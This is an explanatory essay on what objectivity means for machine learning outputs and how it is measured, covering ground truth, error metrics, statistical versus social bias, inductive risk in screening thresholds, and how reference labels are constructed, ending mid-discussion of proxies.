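# Objectivity in machine learning outputs: what it means and how it is measured

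## Outputs, reference labels and two kinds of error

People who ask for objectivity in machine learning want a model's outputs to be true to the facts and free of bias. A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models sort photographs, estimate prices, forecast rain and answer questions in prose. Checking any of them starts with comparing its outputs with reference labels, which are the answers treated as correct.

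Suppose a model receives a satellite picture of a field in Indiana, taken early in the growing season, and returns the word "corn". A surveyor who visited the field that week recorded "soybeans". "Corn" is the model's *output*, which can be a category, as here, or a number, a probability or a text. "Soybeans" is the *reference label*, the recorded answer that an evaluator compares with the output. The two disagree, so the evaluator marks the output wrong.

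One field gives little evidence, so the evaluator repeats the comparison over many. These fields and their labels make up the *test set*. The evaluator then applies a rule, the *metric*, that turns all the comparisons into one figure. The fields in the test set should be new to the model, which could otherwise score well by having stored the answers. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how computer scientists routinely build an algorithm on one part of the labelled data and evaluate it on another.

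People who test language models, the programs that answer in text, use slightly different terms for the same process. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), calls a single question a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial". Some items have a set answer. When an item allows many good answers, a person or a second model grades the text against a written standard.

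### The term "ground truth"

Practitioners call the set of reference labels the *ground truth*. The phrase comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Its specialists, in work much like the survey of the Indiana field, needed somebody on the ground to check what the instruments had recorded. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched dictionaries, journals and the CIA's online archive for early uses. An older sense, "a fundamental truth", dates back to a poem of 1833. The measuring sense appears in three CIA papers on aerial reconnaissance from January and February 1964. A footnote in one defines it as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. In another, the ground truth for a flight includes hourly weather reports for the previous 24 hours, flash photographs, airport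 logs and an analysis of the exposed materials in each target area. The earliest civilian use he found was printed in 1965. Woodhouse could not determine who coined the phrase, but he thinks it most likely came from military reconnaissance.

Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, told a United Nations meeting in Brazil that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because mistakes in collection had sometimes made the data false. He preferred "surface observations". Hoffer worked on crop mapping at Purdue University, and the example of corn being confused with soybeans comes from him. The two plants look nothing alike to a person, but for several weeks early in the season they reflect light so similarly that a scanner has trouble separating them. He also found that a label can become out of date. When his laboratory compared water temperatures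 taken at the surface with those taken from an aircraft, a two-hour gap between the readings was critical.

The phrase "ground truth" passed into computing along with the task of classifying images. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information* (Joyce, 1978), written for NASA, explains how to collect field data for a "supervised" computer classification of satellite images. "Supervised" is still the word for learning from labelled examples. In supervised classification, analysts use the field data to fit the program as well as to check it. The term also came to cover references that were not collected on the ground. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, points to a 1977 source, cited in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, that takes an original image as the ground truth, and she writes that "ground" has become a metaphor in machine learning. Woodhouse (2021) counted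 about 6,100 remote sensing articles that had used the term since 1965, and more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

According to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, the term now denotes a dataset that practitioners view as containing the true values of some concept. The words "view as" matter because people and instruments produced the labels and may have got them wrong. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, since rain gauges and thermometers also err. In its guide to checking forecasts, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says that forecasters mostly ignore errors in the observations, and that this is acceptable where those errors are much smaller than the errors of the forecast. The arithmetic that follows assumes that the labels are right.

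### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest metric is *accuracy*, the share of outputs that match their reference labels. The working group illustrates it with an invented year of daily forecasts, each of them either "rain" or "no rain":

| | Rain fell | No rain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "rain" | 82 | 38 |
| Forecast "no rain" | 23 | 222 |

The forecast was right on 82 + 222 = 304 days out of 365, an accuracy of 83%, and wrong on the other 61. On 38 of those days the forecast was "rain" but the day stayed dry. This error is called a *false positive*, or false alarm. The remaining 23 were *false negatives*, or misses, where the forecast was "no rain" but it rained.

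Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, which can mislead. A forecaster who wrote "no rain" every day of that year would be right 260 times, for an accuracy of 71%, but would miss every wet day. The rarer the event, the higher this strategy scores. One error may also be more serious than the other. The working group gives the example of fog at an airport, where a missed fog is so expensive that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog too often and accepting the false alarms.

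Rates also need a stated denominator. Those 38 false alarms are 15% of the 260 dry days but 32% of the 120 days with a forecast of rain. Meteorologists call the first figure the false alarm rate and the second the false alarm ratio. A reader cannot tell how good the forecast was from either figure without knowing its denominator.

Evaluators often compute a language model's accuracy as the plain average of its scores on all the questions in a test. NIST, the US standards institute, asks them to state whether they mean accuracy on those questions or on the wider range of questions the test represents. Readers usually want to know the second, which carries more uncertainty.

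In the rain table, the forecaster predicted rain on 120 days and rain fell on 105, so the forecaster predicted rain too often. If there had been 23 false alarms to match the 23 misses, the errors would have balanced and the forecaster would have predicted the correct number of wet days, 105, but would still have been wrong on 46 days.

### Two models and ten houses

The distinction between random and systematic error is older than machine learning. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *random error* as the component that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. The rest of the error is *systematic error*. If someone weighs a bag of flour twenty times on a kitchen scale and the readings vary by a gram or two, that variation is random error. If nobody zeroed the scale and the readings centre on a figure 30 grams too high,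 those 30 grams are systematic error. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of the random error but does not reduce the 30-gram error.

This example shows how the two kinds of error combine when outputs are numbers. Two models value the same ten houses, each truly worth 200,000 dollars. Model A returns 210,000 for every house. Model B returns 210,000 for five of them and 190,000 for the other five.

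The error on a house is the output minus the true value. The average of the ten errors, signs included, is the *mean error*, which statisticians call *bias*. It shows whether the outputs are too high or too low on average. The usual measure of overall closeness is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared errors. Squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large errors more weight. The *variance* of the errors measures their scatter and is the average squared distance of each error from the mean error.

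| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | +10,000 on all ten | +10,000 on five, −10,000 on five |
| Mean error (bias) | 10,000 | 0 |
| Bias squared | 100,000,000 | 0 |
| Variance of the errors | 0 | 100,000,000 |
| Mean squared error | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The last row is the sum of the two rows above it, and this holds for any set of errors:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

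If e is the error on one house and b is the mean error, then e = b + (e − b), and squaring gives e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)². When we average over all the houses, the first term stays b². The middle term averages to zero because deviations from a mean always do. The average of the last term is, by definition, the variance of the errors. The mean squared error is therefore b² plus the variance.

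So the two models are equally far from the truth on every house, but only B is unbiased. Being unbiased and being close to the truth are separate properties. A third model that valued every house at 201,000 would be biased, but it would be more useful than B to anyone selling a house, because its mean squared error would be a hundred times smaller.

Which property matters depends on the use. A bank that holds all ten houses as security cares about the total, which B gets exactly right at 2,000,000 and A overstates by 100,000. The owner of one house needs an accurate estimate for that house, which B's average error of zero does not guarantee.

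The two kinds of error also need different corrections. Subtracting 10,000 from each of A's valuations makes them all correct, but no single correction improves B's. A rule of thumb from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is to compare the mean error with the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Correcting the bias is safe if the two are similar, but dangerous if the average size is much larger, because the high and low errors are then cancelling out.

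Most real errors combine bias and scatter. The working group's guide includes ten temperature forecasts with the temperatures that followed. The forecasts were too warm by 0.8 degrees on average, and their mean squared error was 10. Bias squared accounts for only 0.64 of that error, and scatter accounts for the rest. Subtracting 0.8 degrees from every forecast would therefore remove the bias but reduce the mean squared error only to 9.36.

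The table doesn't show whether B's errors are *random*. They vary from house to house, but B may return the same 190,000 for the same house every time it is run. In the JCGM's sense, such an error would be systematic for that house, even though it cancels against another house's error in the average. An evaluator has to run the same item more than once to find out, which is one reason tests of language models often involve several trials per question.

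### Two meanings of "bias"

So far "bias" has meant a tendency for errors to go in one direction. In ordinary speech the word more often means favouring a group of people or one side in politics. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, in which a lopsided weight makes the ball curve. It credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with the sense of a gap between an estimate and the true value. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the word to computer systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others.

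Researchers have not clearly distinguished these two kinds of error. Ghosh and Wilson read 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading venues and found that 155 never gave a working definition of it. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort 6,520 articles by topic and found two broad conceptions of bias, a technical one about how well an algorithm performs and a sociotechnical one about what it does to people. Some of the articles use the word for a setting that engineers tune, not for a fault.

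The ten houses show that the two meanings of bias are different. Model A has a bias of 10,000 but favours nobody, since every owner gains the same amount. Now suppose that the five houses B overvalues are all east of a river and the five it undervalues are all west of it. B's overall bias is still zero, but its errors consistently favour the eastern owners. An evaluator who averaged over all ten houses would miss this, while one who compared the errors of the two groups would see it. The two meanings are also connected, because B is statistically biased within each district, upwards in the east and downwards in the west. Stinson (2022) similarly argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that statistical bias can lead to morally significant bias.

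A *slant*, meaning a lean towards one side of a political or moral dispute, is harder to detect with arithmetic. A writer or a model can produce it through selection, emphasis or tone as well as through the claims it makes. Suppose a language model, asked about rent control, returns six true sentences, all findings that opponents of rent control like to cite. A fact-checker would find no errors to average, but the text would still have a slant. Conversely, a thermometer that reads two degrees high has statistical bias but no slant.

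A single definition of bias may cover all these cases. Public Discourse (2023), reviewing a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, reports his view that bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The account is attractive, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of norm. For a house price, the norm is the true value, and somebody can look up the sale price. For the owners on either side of the river, it is equal treatment, which requires a decision about what to equalise. For rent control, it is presumably fairness to both sides, and nobody can determine what that is by measurement.

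A person who asks for an objective output may want any of these things, and an evaluator cannot test for objectivity until they agree on which one. What must be true of an output for it to count as objective, and how can that be measured numerically?

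## What "objective" can mean

Someone who calls an output objective may mean that it is true, that nobody's wishes shaped it, that it came from a fixed procedure, or that people of different outlooks would all accept it. An output can have any of these properties without the others. John's *Objectivity in Science* reports that the philosopher Marianne Janack found thirteen senses of the word in the literature. Most of them are variants of these four.

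### Four definitions

An output has *truth* if it matches the facts. The output "corn" is objective in this sense if corn was growing in the field. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger call "objective" in this sense a success word, meaning that a false claim does not qualify, however carefully someone arrived at it. Evaluators measure truth with accuracy or mean squared error, which works only if the labels are right.

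An output has *freedom from values* if the same evidence would produce the same output whatever anybody wanted or stood to gain. "Anybody" includes the developers, the customer and the annotators who supplied the reference labels. Philosophers usually exclude only moral, political and personal values, which they call *contextual*. They allow *cognitive* values, such as simplicity and predictive accuracy, because they take these as signs that a theory is true. One test is to give the same evidence to people with opposed interests and compare the results.

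An output comes from a *fixed procedure* if rules determine it completely, so that everyone who applies them to the same input gets the same result. Grading a multiple-choice exam with an answer key is an example. The natural measure is the share of repeat runs that agree.

An output has *wide acceptance* if people who start from different standpoints would accept it after examining the evidence and hearing each other's objections. The philosopher Helen Longino lists what a community needs for this: channels for criticism, shared standards, willingness to change in response to criticism, and equal authority among qualified members. An evaluator can show the output to a varied group and count how many accept it, but must first decide who belongs in the group.

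Reiss and Sprenger drew a broader distinction in the first version of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Scientific Objectivity* (2014). *Product objectivity* means that the results of science accurately represent the external world. *Process objectivity* means that its methods depend neither on social and ethical values nor on a scientist's individual bias. Truth concerns the product, since anyone can compare the output "corn" with the field without knowing anything about the model. Freedom from values and a fixed procedure concern the process, and nobody can determine either from the output alone. Wide acceptance involves both, because people judge the product, but their verdict deserves more weight after a good discussion.

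The philosopher Heather Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, makes finer divisions. She distinguishes eight senses and groups them by what one would inspect to see whether a result deserves the word:

| What to inspect | Douglas's senses | Nearest meaning above |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | *Manipulable*: people can reliably use the result to do other things. *Convergent*: independent methods give the same result | Evidence of truth |
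| One person's reasoning | *Detached*: values do not replace evidence. *Value-free*: values play no part. *Value-neutral*: the position is balanced across a range of values | Freedom from values |
| Social processes | *Procedural*: the result is the same whoever does the work. *Concordant*: observers agree when asked. *Interactive*: they agree after argument | Fixed procedure; wide acceptance |

Her list includes only senses of objectivity that people can check in practice. It leaves out truth because she knows of no way to check that a piece of knowledge is independent of all human knowers. People can check whether a result keeps working when they use it, and whether unrelated methods lead to it.

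### Truth and procedure in scientific pictures

*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) studies scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books of fields such as anatomy. It finds that scientists cared about making accurate illustrations long before they cared about keeping their own judgment out of them.

In the eighteenth century the ideal was *truth-to-nature*. Bernhard Albinus, an anatomist at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton in 1747. His artist copied a real skeleton square by square through two grids, and Albinus checked the positions of the bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it. He then corrected the skeleton's imperfections in the drawings. He wanted to show the best pattern of nature, which no single skeleton quite matched, and he relied on his own judgement to find it.

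*Mechanical objectivity* arose in the mid-nineteenth century. Its followers distrusted the observer's judgement and tried to let cameras and other instruments record each specimen as it was. Galison (2015), in *The Journalist, the Scientist, and Objectivity*, gives the example of Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig. Funke drew what he saw through the eyepiece, including yellowed edges and distorted corners that he knew came from the optics and the sample. He kept these flaws in his atlas because leaving them out would have meant interfering with the image.

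In the twentieth century many scientists turned to *trained judgement*. They accepted that personal judgement was unavoidable and tried to make it reliable through training. A 2008 American Scientist review of Daston and Galison's later book mentions laboratory staff who learned to read particle tracks in photographs and lines in the spectra of stars.

Supervised learning often combines the last two ideals. A radiologist labels scans by trained judgement, and a model then mechanically applies what it has learned from those labels. Its outputs therefore still reflect the radiologist's judgement, even though they look mechanical.

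### Four test cases

The four meanings give different verdicts on the same output:

| | Truth | Freedom from values | Fixed procedure | Wide acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer that reads two degrees high | No | Yes | Yes | Only until someone checks |
| Lucky guess | Yes | Yes | No | Only after someone checks |
| Model that copies its annotators' prejudices | No, where prejudice changed the label | No | Yes | No |
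| True report compiled for a partisan purpose | Yes, sentence by sentence | No | No | Each sentence, but not the selection |

A thermometer shows 22°C in a room that is at 20°C. Nobody gains from the error, and everyone who reads the dial gets the same wrong number. If they have no other instrument, they will all accept it. Converting the reading to Fahrenheit would not reveal the error because, as Douglas points out, agreement between the two scales shows only that one can be converted into the other by a fixed rule. She recommends a more independent check, such as an infrared scan.

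More thermometers of the same make would not help either. Early investigators found that mercury, air and water thermometers gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, and they chose air because air thermometers agreed best with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Hasok Chang's history, notes that this gave them a reliable instrument but not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen reserves the word "objectivity" for dealing with risks of error that come from human failings, such as illusions and collective biases, so a faulty thermometer would not count as a failure of objectivity.

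Suppose a model picks at random among four answers and gets the right one. A second run would probably give a different answer, and over 100 such questions the model would get about 25 right. A single correct output is therefore weak evidence about the model. Repeatability can also be worthless as evidence. If a programmer fixes the random seed, the model will give the same answer every time, whoever runs it, even though the answer was still picked at random.

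The prejudiced model might come from a recruitment firm whose recruiters sorted thousands of old applications into "strong" and "weak" and marked down people from one district whatever their qualifications. A model that reproduces these labels exactly will score 100% accuracy against them. Its outputs are still false for the able applicants from that district, and recruiters with different attitudes would have produced a model with different outputs. The model has no stake in the outcome, which may be why people take such outputs for impartial. Douglas quotes the philosopher Arthur Fine: "Bias and the impersonal are quite happy companions." The recruiters might all accept the outputs, but Douglas warns that observers who share values can all overlook the same thing. John describes a similar case, in which an examiner follows the marking guidelines exactly but suspects that they are a poor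 measure of ability. She is objective in a purely procedural sense, but scientific objectivity normally implies that the procedure also helps people represent the world well.

The partisan report comes from a campaign office and lists twelve failures of a city's bus service. All twelve happened as described, but a rival office would have picked a different twelve incidents from the same records, so the report is slanted, like the six true sentences about rent control. A partisan motive alone does not make a report slanted. If the office had published the complete records hoping to embarrass the mayor, its motive would have been just as partisan, but the content would not have depended on it. Most philosophers of science accept that interests influence which questions people study and how they use the results. They argue only about the stages in between, when people gather evidence and accept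 conclusions.

No two columns of the table are the same, so establishing one kind of objectivity does not establish another. Douglas likewise concludes that none of her eight senses reduces to any other. In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Hennig (2015) propose replacing the word "objectivity" with four more specific terms: transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality.

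### The argument from inductive risk

Some philosophers doubt that a classification can be free of values once somebody has to act on it. The best-known version of their argument, called the argument from inductive risk, is Richard Rudner's from 1953. Rudner argued that scientists deciding whether to accept a hypothesis must weigh the consequences of accepting a false one against those of rejecting a true one. For example, people could die from side effects if scientists wrongly judge a drug safe, or from lack of treatment if they wrongly judge it unsafe.

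For a model that screens for cancer, the argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence from a scan is never conclusive, so some chance of error remains.
2. Acting on the evidence requires a threshold. The clinic recalls women whose probability of cancer is above it and does not recall the rest.
3. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms, and a higher one means the reverse.
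4. The evidence does not settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. That depends on how bad each error is.
5. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a value judgement.

Suppose that 100 women out of 10,000 have cancer. A model gives 100 women a probability of 40%, and 40 of them have the disease. It gives 800 women a probability of 5%, and again 40 have it. The remaining 9,100 get about 0.2%, and 20 of them have it. The model's probabilities are right for each group, but the clinic still has to choose a threshold:

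| Threshold | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 98.8% |
| 2% | 900 | 80 | 20 | 820 | 91.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% finds 40 more cancers and causes 760 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra cancer. Nothing in the scans shows whether finding those cancers is worth the additional false alarms.

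A little algebra connects the threshold to the values behind it. Let M be the harm of a missed cancer, F the harm of a false alarm, and p the probability that a woman has cancer. The expected harm of not recalling her is pM, and the expected harm of recalling her is (1 − p)F. Recalling her does less harm when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold should be 10% if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, 2% if it is 49 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally bad, in which case this clinic would recall nobody.

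That last policy also has the highest accuracy in the table, because accuracy gives every error the same weight. So a developer who maximises accuracy is still making a value judgement, and one that few patients would share. A better model would make fewer errors of both kinds, but unless it made none, somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

### Jeffrey's reply and the rejoinder

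Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. He was thinking of general laws, which have so many uses that nobody could take all the possible consequences into account when deciding whether to accept one.

The reply suits a screening model, which already returns probabilities. One clinic may recall women with a probability of 5% while another does not, and a woman who knows her probability may prefer to decide for herself. Someone still has to weigh false alarms against missed cases, but the developer does not have to, and the 5% estimate is the same whoever makes the decision.

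Isaac Levi offered a different defence in 1960. He argued that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards, such as the 5% significance level for rejecting a hypothesis, and that these may leave the individual no room for ethical judgement. A national threshold for cancer screening would do the same for a radiologist. But the people who set the standard would still have to make the value judgement.

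Douglas replies to both that values enter before anyone has a probability to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her example, a series of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous. Researchers also had to choose a method for extrapolating from high laboratory doses to the low doses people ordinarily encounter. In both cases they had to consider what would happen to the public if they underestimated the risk.

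The same thing can happen in screening. Pathologists had diagnosed 40 cancers among the 800 women with a probability of 5%. Suppose 10 of these cancers were borderline and stricter pathologists would have called them benign. A model trained on the stricter labels would give this group a probability of 30 out of 800, or 3.75%. A clinic with a threshold of 4% would recall all 800 women under the original labels and none under the stricter ones.

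Douglas seems to be right that reporting a probability does not remove values from the work, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful. The developer can publish both figures, 3.75% and 5%, and state which diagnostic practice each assumes. Gregor Betz recommended something similar in 2013, arguing that scientists can largely avoid contextual value judgements by expressing their uncertainty carefully enough. Reiss and Sprenger object that this does not address choices made earlier in the research, though they think it may be worth separating evidence from values at the final stage anyway. No developer could disclose every earlier choice, but disclosing the ones that would change a clinic's decision seems feasible.

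### What remains of the value-free ideal

The *value-free ideal* is the principle that scientists should minimise the influence of contextual values when they gather evidence and assess theories. Rudner argues against a different claim, that scientists can in principle do this work without any contextual value judgements. Even if he is right, scientists can still try to approach the ideal without fully reaching it. After reviewing the objections, Reiss and Sprenger suggest keeping the ideal as a first approximation, since nobody has a general theory of which values do harm.

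Douglas would replace the value-free ideal with a narrower rule. Values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not take the place of evidence. A clinic follows this rule if it lowers its threshold for recalling women from 10% to 2% because it fears missing cancers. A developer breaks the rule by changing a woman's stated probability from 5% to 12% for the same reason, so that clinics will recall her.

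Much of the ideal still applies to a classifier. The probability should depend on the evidence as far as the developers can manage, and someone with the authority to weigh the errors should set the threshold openly. These two steps are not always easy to separate. Reiss and Sprenger imagine a scientist who fears wrongly accepting a hypothesis and so picks a statistical model that tends to count against it. This could be reasonable caution or an argument towards a conclusion chosen in advance. An evaluator can sometimes detect skewed probabilities in a classifier by checking its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If only 5% of the women to whom the model gives a 12% probability of cancer turn out to have it, something has pushed the probabilities up.

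A chatbot can meet less of the ideal, because it has no single threshold for somebody else to set. If a user describes a lump and the chatbot answers "probably nothing" or "see a doctor this week", its choice of words acts as the threshold. Jeffrey's point about general laws applies to chatbots, since the same chatbot serves people with very different stakes. It could give them a probability and leave the decision to them.

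But most answers contain more than a probability, and they leave out nearly everything that is true. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observes that most truths, such as the total number of offside positions in a low-level football competition, interest nobody, and that people need values to pick out the ones worth pursuing. Some words also describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a technology "dangerous" is both describing what it may do and judging the risk. A developer can still insist that nobody's wishes alter the dates and figures in an answer, but cannot say the same about which facts the answer includes or how it is worded.

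Values also enter through training. Developers commonly have people rank a chatbot's outputs and then adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI made a value judgement about what makes a good answer when it told its raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and another when it reversed that order for the final evaluations.

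González Barman and his co-authors therefore do not try to remove values. Drawing on Douglas's value-neutral and interactive senses, they argue that a more varied group of raters would make the outputs more balanced, even if no single rater was balanced. They base this on how scientific communities work, report no experiment of their own, and grant that the lessons from science do not correspond directly to issues in AI. Having raters rank outputs separately is also closer to an opinion poll than to the discussion that Douglas's interactive sense requires. They also propose a diverse panel that would debate the instructions for raters, which comes closer to that discussion. Even this panel would need to limit the views it considered. They would not let racist or sexist values guide the instructions, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding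 what else to rule out.

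## Where ground truth comes from

Somebody has to produce the reference labels before an evaluator can compare outputs with them. In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Högberg and colleagues distinguish four sources of labels: direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd agreement, and synthetic data. They argue that all four involve human choices, so no ground truth is simply the truth.

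### Four sources and a case for each

Even direct measurement, which looks like the most objective source of ground truth, depends on people choosing the instrument, where to point it and how often to take a reading. One team cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had an image of the spot without it and a later image with it, because the two dates bracketed its formation. A crater that formed recently in a place with no earlier photograph would count as "not fresh", regardless of its appearance.

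Ground truth can come from expert interpretation. For example, a much-used dataset describes mushrooms by their physical characteristics and labels each one edible or poisonous, based on the Audubon Society's field guide to North American mushrooms. The dataset labels mushrooms of "unknown edibility" as poisonous without recording which they were. An evaluator using these labels will mark a model wrong for calling one of those mushrooms edible, even if it is safe to eat.

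About 49,000 paid workers from 167 countries labeled ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image classifiers. They checked whether a given thing appeared in a picture, and the builders kept the pictures on which enough workers agreed. The pictures came from Flickr and other websites in the 2000s, so they are a sample of what some people chose to post at that time.

Some datasets take their labels from more than one source. *Mars Terrain Segmentation with Less Labels* (2022) uses pictures from the Curiosity rover with soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks marked. Volunteers labelled the 16,064 training images, but the 322 test images have labels that three experts agreed on unanimously. The evaluation skips pixels without a label. If people could not agree on those pixels, the score covers mainly the easy ones.

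Synthetic data can provide labels that are more certain than a radiologist's judgment. Researchers inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to compare a neural network with human readers, so they knew exactly where those nodules were. But they had to decide what a nodule should look like, and a model that finds artificial nodules may do worse on real ones.

### The Mars terrain classifier

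Another of the Mars cases comes with numbers. A European team built a classifier to map the terrain at possible landing sites for the Rosalind Franklin rover. It scored 74% with 14 terrain classes and 92% with 5 coarser ones. Högberg and colleagues describe these figures as the accuracies of two classifiers, the second trained on a new ground truth. The developers' own account differs. Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020), in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, report both figures for the final run of the model, and the metric is not accuracy but mean *intersection over union*. For one class, this is:

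intersection over union = correct pixels / (correct pixels + false positives + false negatives)

The mean is the average over all classes, and grouping similar classes almost always raises it. Suppose an image has 50 pixels of smooth bedrock and 50 of rugged bedrock, and the model mistakes 10 of each for the other. Each class then has 40 correct pixels, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, so it scores 40/60, or 67%. If the evaluator merges both classes into "bedrock", all 100 pixels are correct and the score rises to 100%, even though the Martian terrain and the model are the same.

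Högberg and colleagues classify this case as direct measurement, but people labelled the roughly 1,500 training images by hand, so it could equally count as expert interpretation.

### The argument and the units objection

The argument of the position paper has three steps:

1. Every reference label rests on choices: which sources of knowledge to trust, how to interpret observations, which values to record, and who assigns and checks the labels.
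2. Other choices would have produced other labels for the same task.
3. So any ground truth is one of several that people could have constructed, and none is simply the truth.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that reliability is "situated", meaning that a model is reliable only in contexts like the one its labels came from. They cite a public collection of MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. The performance of a model trained on that collection fell by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

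The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is less secure, because choosing a question or a unit does not make the answer a matter of choice. A room at 20°C is also at 68°F. People invented both scales, but nobody chose how warm the room is. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a similar example, a person's height. Somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once they have decided, the person's height has one value.

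The conclusion can be read as saying that a dataset is never the same thing as the facts it is supposed to record, which follows from the first two steps. It can also be read as the stronger claim that there are no facts for the labels to match, but the steps don't support that. Högberg and colleagues mostly need only the weaker claim, though they sometimes sound as if they hold the stronger one, for example when they call the making of ground truths "contingent, and therefore subjective".

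The objection is stronger against some of their cases than others. Going from 14 terrain classes to 5 is much like changing units, because anyone who has the finer label can work out the coarser one, and the two never contradict each other. Mission planners can choose whichever set suits the rover. But the objection doesn't resolve where one class ends and another begins. Barrett and colleagues report that many of the surface classes shade into each other, so there may be no sharp line between "smooth" and "rugged". Two careful annotators could draw it in different places without either making a mistake.

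The crater case shows that a label can be false even though everyone followed the definition. It isn't evidence against there being a true answer, because the complaint that a fresh crater was labeled "not fresh" makes sense only if the date the crater formed is a fact.

Similarly, a mushroom's effect on the people who eat it does not depend on who compiled the dataset. But the compiler labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous". Unlike a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, this can't be reversed, because nobody can now tell which "poisonous" mushrooms were merely unknown. The choice also involved a value judgement, like a clinic's decision to set a low threshold for recalling patients. Treating unknown mushrooms as poisonous is good advice for foragers, but labelling them that way makes the dataset a poor record of what biologists know.

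The positions of the artificial lung nodules are facts about the altered scans, but a score on artificial nodules may not carry over to real ones. ImageNet raises a related problem. Högberg and colleagues cite a study by Recht and others, which found that changing how the images were sampled could greatly change the measured accuracy, even when the source and the rest of the process stayed the same. Somebody has to specify which pictures the model is meant to handle before any one sample can be considered the right one.

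The strongest cases for the position paper are those in which annotators disagree without anyone being wrong, as they may over whether a sentence sounds positive. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow for both situations. Their basic model is an equation from survey research:

recorded label = true label + error

In one version, each item has a single true label for all annotators, while in the other, the true label may differ between annotators. The paper includes a method for assessing which version better fits a set of labels. Deciding this for each set of labels seems more promising than choosing one version for all ground truths, because a crater's age and a sentence's tone are such different things.

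### How Högberg and colleagues answer their critics

Högberg and colleagues reply to four objections, of which the closest to the point about units is that datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts. They answer that other choices would have led to a different ground truth, and that ignoring this makes it harder to find better ones. This shows that alternatives exist, but not that they would be equally true. If some are better, something must make them better, and in many cases it will be a closer match with the facts.

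Medical experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, and crowds vary as well, so neither is an infallible or neutral source of ground truth. There can still be a correct answer when experts disagree, since a biopsy may show which of two radiologists was right about a tumour.

One argument is that more or better data would not solve the problem, because no amount of data removes the element of choice. This is right about the line between smooth and rugged bedrock, but less convincing about the craters, where more photographs would correct some of the labels.

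The last objection is that documenting all these choices is too much work. They accept that it takes work, but think it is necessary for using ground truths appropriately, and they would weigh the effort against the consequences of overestimating how well a model performs. Their main practical advice is to record the choices, build more than one ground truth for the same task and compare the results. An evaluator can follow this advice without accepting the stronger claim about truth.

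### Constructs and proxies

The objection about units is strongest when everyone knows what the labels measure, as they do with a thermometer marked "°C". But a column headed "risk" or "need" may measure something else entirely.

Social scientists call the thing they want to measure a *construct*. Researchers can't measure constructs such as health need, teaching ability or the tendency to commit crimes directly, so they use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that they take to stand for the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy.

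Correct records can still produce a wrong value if there is a small mismatch between what they measure and what they are used to measure. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived during a one-month window. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system would record a monthly income of £2,000 even though the claimant earned £1,000 a month.

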